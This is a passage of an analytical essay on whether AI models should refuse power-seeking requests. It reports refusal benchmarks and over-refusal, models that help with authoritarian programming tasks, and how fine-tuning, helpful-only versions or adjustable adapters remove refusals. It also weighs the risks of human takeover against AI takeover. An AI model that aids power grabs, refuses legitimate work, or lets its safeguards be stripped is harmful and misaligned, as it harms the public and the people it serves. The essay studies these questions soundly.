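The clause helps least in the many cases that fall between campaigns and coups. A company that buys its three biggest rivals, or a government that adds friendly judges to a court, may be acting legally and in public while removing the checks on itself. Claude would have to judge when such moves go too far, usually after hearing only one side.

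### Do models refuse in practice?

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They wrote 576 requests that would shift power in settings such as workplaces, markets and governments, and 192 that would not shift power but that a cautious model might decline for other reasons. None of the requests mentioned a harmful or illegal method.

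| What the request would do | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Nobody's power changes | 20.3% |

The three kinds of power-shifting request had the same order of refusal rates in all 24 models. When the user wanted to take power, refusals also rose with the number of people who would lose it, from 13.8% if the target was an individual to 41.3% if it was a whole society. Models therefore seem to have some general tendency to refuse to help with power grabs. But they helped with most requests to take power from a society, and average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2% across models, so a user whom one model refuses can try another.

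These rates don't show how often models would help with a coup, because none of the requests involved anything criminal. Some refusals may also have been mistakes, since taking power from someone can be justified, as when workers try to weaken an abusive employer. Martorell and colleagues tested the models with reasoning switched off, and a preliminary check on eight models suggests that models refuse less often when it is on.

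The right answer is clearer in Hall's test. In March 2026 he gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians, such as building a surveillance system to find dissidents. When he asked directly, Claude and ChatGPT resisted every time and Gemini resisted most of the time. Grok complied with half of the direct requests and DeepSeek with nearly 80%.

Hall then made the purpose less obvious by asking for routine programming help on software whose code still made its authoritarian aim clear. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database of citizens' social credit scores. Claude Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics, though it once refused to improve code for identifying dissidents. Other AI models scored the responses, and Hall hadn't yet compared their scores with people's, but a result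 this lopsided probably doesn't depend on the scoring.

The programming result is the most worrying one because most of the work of a dictatorship consists of similar tasks. A ministry helping to end democracy would ask one AI agent to merge two databases and another to speed up a search, and neither agent might have enough context to object. Human clerks also see only part of the work, but they could learn what it is for by reading the news and talking to one another.

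Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy", which it credits to Hall's work. The measure covers help with planning coups, tampering with elections and political surveillance. It is part of a wider audit in which AI investigators run about 2,600 sessions with each model and another model scores the results. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Opus 4.8 did better on the measure than earlier models and that Mythos seemed to do better still. Hall wants the next scenarios kept secret because developers can train a model against a known test, and the model may then learn only how to pass it.

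A customer's standing instructions can also undo good behaviour. *AuAu* (2026) describes tests of 17 models from the United States, the European Union, Russia and China, in which a simple instruction to be authoritarian greatly strengthened authoritarian tendencies in all but two. A model that resists an ordinary user's request might therefore comply if the business or ministry that runs it has instructed it to.

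### A veto that nobody elected

When a model refuses a request from an elected government, a private company has in effect decided what that government may do with the model. The Pentagon made this complaint about Anthropic's two limits. The people who write the model's rules answer to their employer, not to voters, and they may be wrong.

Developers also can't be sure what they have trained. Martorell and colleagues repeated their requests with different nationalities and found that models were less willing to help an American user take power from foreigners than to help foreigners take power from an American. The effect was fairly small, but models from both countries' developers showed it, and no developer is known to have intended it. The bias reported in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* is harder to excuse. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what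 people may post, asked ten commercial models for material criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of those about restrictive countries, where leaders are already more protected from criticism.

The usual reply is that a supplier's refusal doesn't stop a government from acting, because the government can use another supplier or its own staff, as the Pentagon did. Soldiers and clerks aren't elected either, and most people are glad that some of them refuse orders.

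But soldiers decide separately whether to obey, while copies of a model share the same training and so tend to decide alike. Suppose a coup needs ten officers, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If ten copies of one model replace them and all act alike, with a one-in-five chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 80%. Real officers influence one another, and copies of a model can respond differently to different prompts, so the real difference is smaller. Still, one company's rule could replace the separate decisions of thousands of people. That makes the rule more like a veto when it works, but it also means nobody else is in a position to refuse if it fails.

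The objection is therefore strong only against broad rules. A model that refuses whatever its developer finds politically distasteful takes decisions away from voters. But refusing to help cancel an election takes nothing from them, because they never gave the government that power. A legislature could also write a narrow rule like this one itself and leave developers only to train models to follow it. Buying models from several developers would help too, for the same reason that a country is safer with ten officers than with one.

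### Values from the public

Another answer to the complaint about unelected companies is to ask the public what values a model should have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements that had broad support into principles and trained a small model on them.

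About half of the public's principles overlapped with the ones Anthropic was using. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine social categories tested, and about as good at language and mathematics. These results support the method more strongly than many people would have expected, since a crowd could plausibly have produced a worse chatbot than specialists do.

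The method works less well on questions about power, because it keeps statements that people on different sides support, and they rarely agree about when a president has gone too far. All the participants were American, though Claude has users around the world. Anthropic also decided what to do with the results, and later used one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3.

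A government could give such an exercise real authority. In 2017 an assembly of 99 randomly chosen Irish citizens heard evidence on abortion and recommended changing the constitution, and voters approved a change in a 2018 referendum. A similar assembly could hear from experts, debate hard cases and draft rules for AI systems in public service. It would still be slow, and models change every few months, so it would do better to agree on a few lasting principles than to write a full constitution.

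### What humanity would want if it knew more

Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who cared about what Fred wanted would give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to do this for humanity, by working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where those wishes agreed.

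This proposal would avoid making today's moral mistakes permanent. If ancient Athenians had built an AI system that followed their actual opinions, it might have protected slavery for ever, even though they might have come to reject slavery with more knowledge and thought. The proposal would also give people less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence, because the result should be the same whoever builds it. It is the furthest of all the alternatives from serving the controller.

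It is also the hardest to check. By design, the system might do something that almost nobody alive approves of, and say that they would approve if they knew more. It would say the same thing if it had made a terrible error. People's improved wishes might also have little in common, and could depend on the order in which people learned things. Yudkowsky himself later said that developers shouldn't attempt this with their first advanced system, and should give it a narrower task that people can supervise.

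### Refusals that a controller can remove

Every alternative to full obedience depends on training, and anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it. That includes the model's developer and, if the model is open-weight, anyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite several studies in which a tiny amount of extra training undid a model's safe behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the finished model cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. It also describes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which Anthropic uses in some of its tests. A developer's executive who wanted help with a coup could try to get hold of such a version instead of using the finished model.

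*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) shows how easily whoever runs an AI model might one day adjust its values. Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude write about 18,000 dialogues and stories in which an AI followed Claude's constitution, then used them to train a small add-on for other models. The operator can change the add-on's strength. The add-on is meant as a defense. It made models far better at resisting attempts to wear them down over many messages, and a company could turn it up during a suspicious conversation. But a controller who found the refusals inconvenient could turn it down. A similar add-on, trained on documents about careful work with no moral content, made the models easier to talk into harmful answers, so a customer who trains a model on harmless documents could weaken its refusals by accident. These experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters,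 far smaller than the leading ones.

Hall concludes in Free Systems that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will "always be able to get around any guardrails". He wants research on constitutions that restrain such people from outside the model.

Controllers can't always get around a model's trained refusals. A customer that rents a model usually can't retrain it, so these refusals limit most businesses and many governments. Even inside a developer, an executive currently needs skilled staff to remove a refusal, just as they would to hide a loyalty in the model. If removing the refusal takes a month, the executive can't get around it tonight by typing an order.

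This protection will weaken as AI takes over that work, because a helpful-only model wouldn't refuse to retrain the other models. The wording of a constitution may then matter less than who can use the helpful-only model, which has none.

### Human rulers or machine rulers?

If a developer must accept more risk of human takeover to reduce the risk of AI takeover, or the reverse, it matters which outcome would be worse. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, argues that a bad human ruler may not be better than a machine, contrary to most people's first thought.

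Davidson points out that today's models are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Evolution often rewarded human cruelty and selfishness, and ordinary life sometimes still does, while developers try to reward models for the opposite. Someone willing to seize the world is also more likely than most people to be ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic too. Davidson thinks vengefulness and sadism are less likely in an AI system.

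But an AI system that seized power wouldn't be typical either. Its takeover would show that its training had failed in at least one very important way, so the kindness of earlier models would be weak evidence about it. Its values might also be so strange that nothing it did with the world would be good for anybody. Davidson accepts both points and claims only that his conclusion is plausible. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI takeover would leave no survivors, a human ruler would be unlikely to be worse.

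Another argument for preferring the human is that great wealth makes sharing cheap even for a selfish ruler, as in the invented country whose budget grew a thousandfold. Suppose AI makes the world economy a thousand times larger than last year's $118 trillion. The ruler would need to care only slightly about other people to give away a thousandth of it. That would be $118 trillion a year, or almost $15,000 for each of about eight billion people, which is roughly today's average income.

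The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't cover every kind of bad ruler. A ruler who enjoys being above other people may want them poor, and one who fears a rebellion may want them weak, however little it would cost to help them. An heir might also be less willing to share than the original ruler. North Korea's government kept its elite comfortable in the 1990s while hundreds of thousands of people starved. But the country was very poor, so its example doesn't show what a ruler with almost unlimited wealth would do.

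The same argument applies to a machine. An AI system with some slight regard for people could give them a thousandth of its resources with as little sacrifice as a human ruler. The argument therefore favours human rule only if a human ruler is more likely to have that regard. This seems probable, because nearly everybody cares about someone, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system does. However, a sadistic ruler could make people's lives worse than death, which an AI system that ignored people would have no reason to do.

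How much this dispute matters depends on the proposed measure. Suppose an alignment method would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% but raise the chance of a human one from 2% to 5%. The method would reduce expected harm unless human rule were more than twice as bad as AI rule, so someone who thought the two equally bad would use it. If the method cut the chance of an AI takeover only to 8%, it would be worth using only if human rule were less than two-thirds as bad as AI rule. People who disagree with Davidson might then make the opposite decision, even if they accepted all these probabilities.
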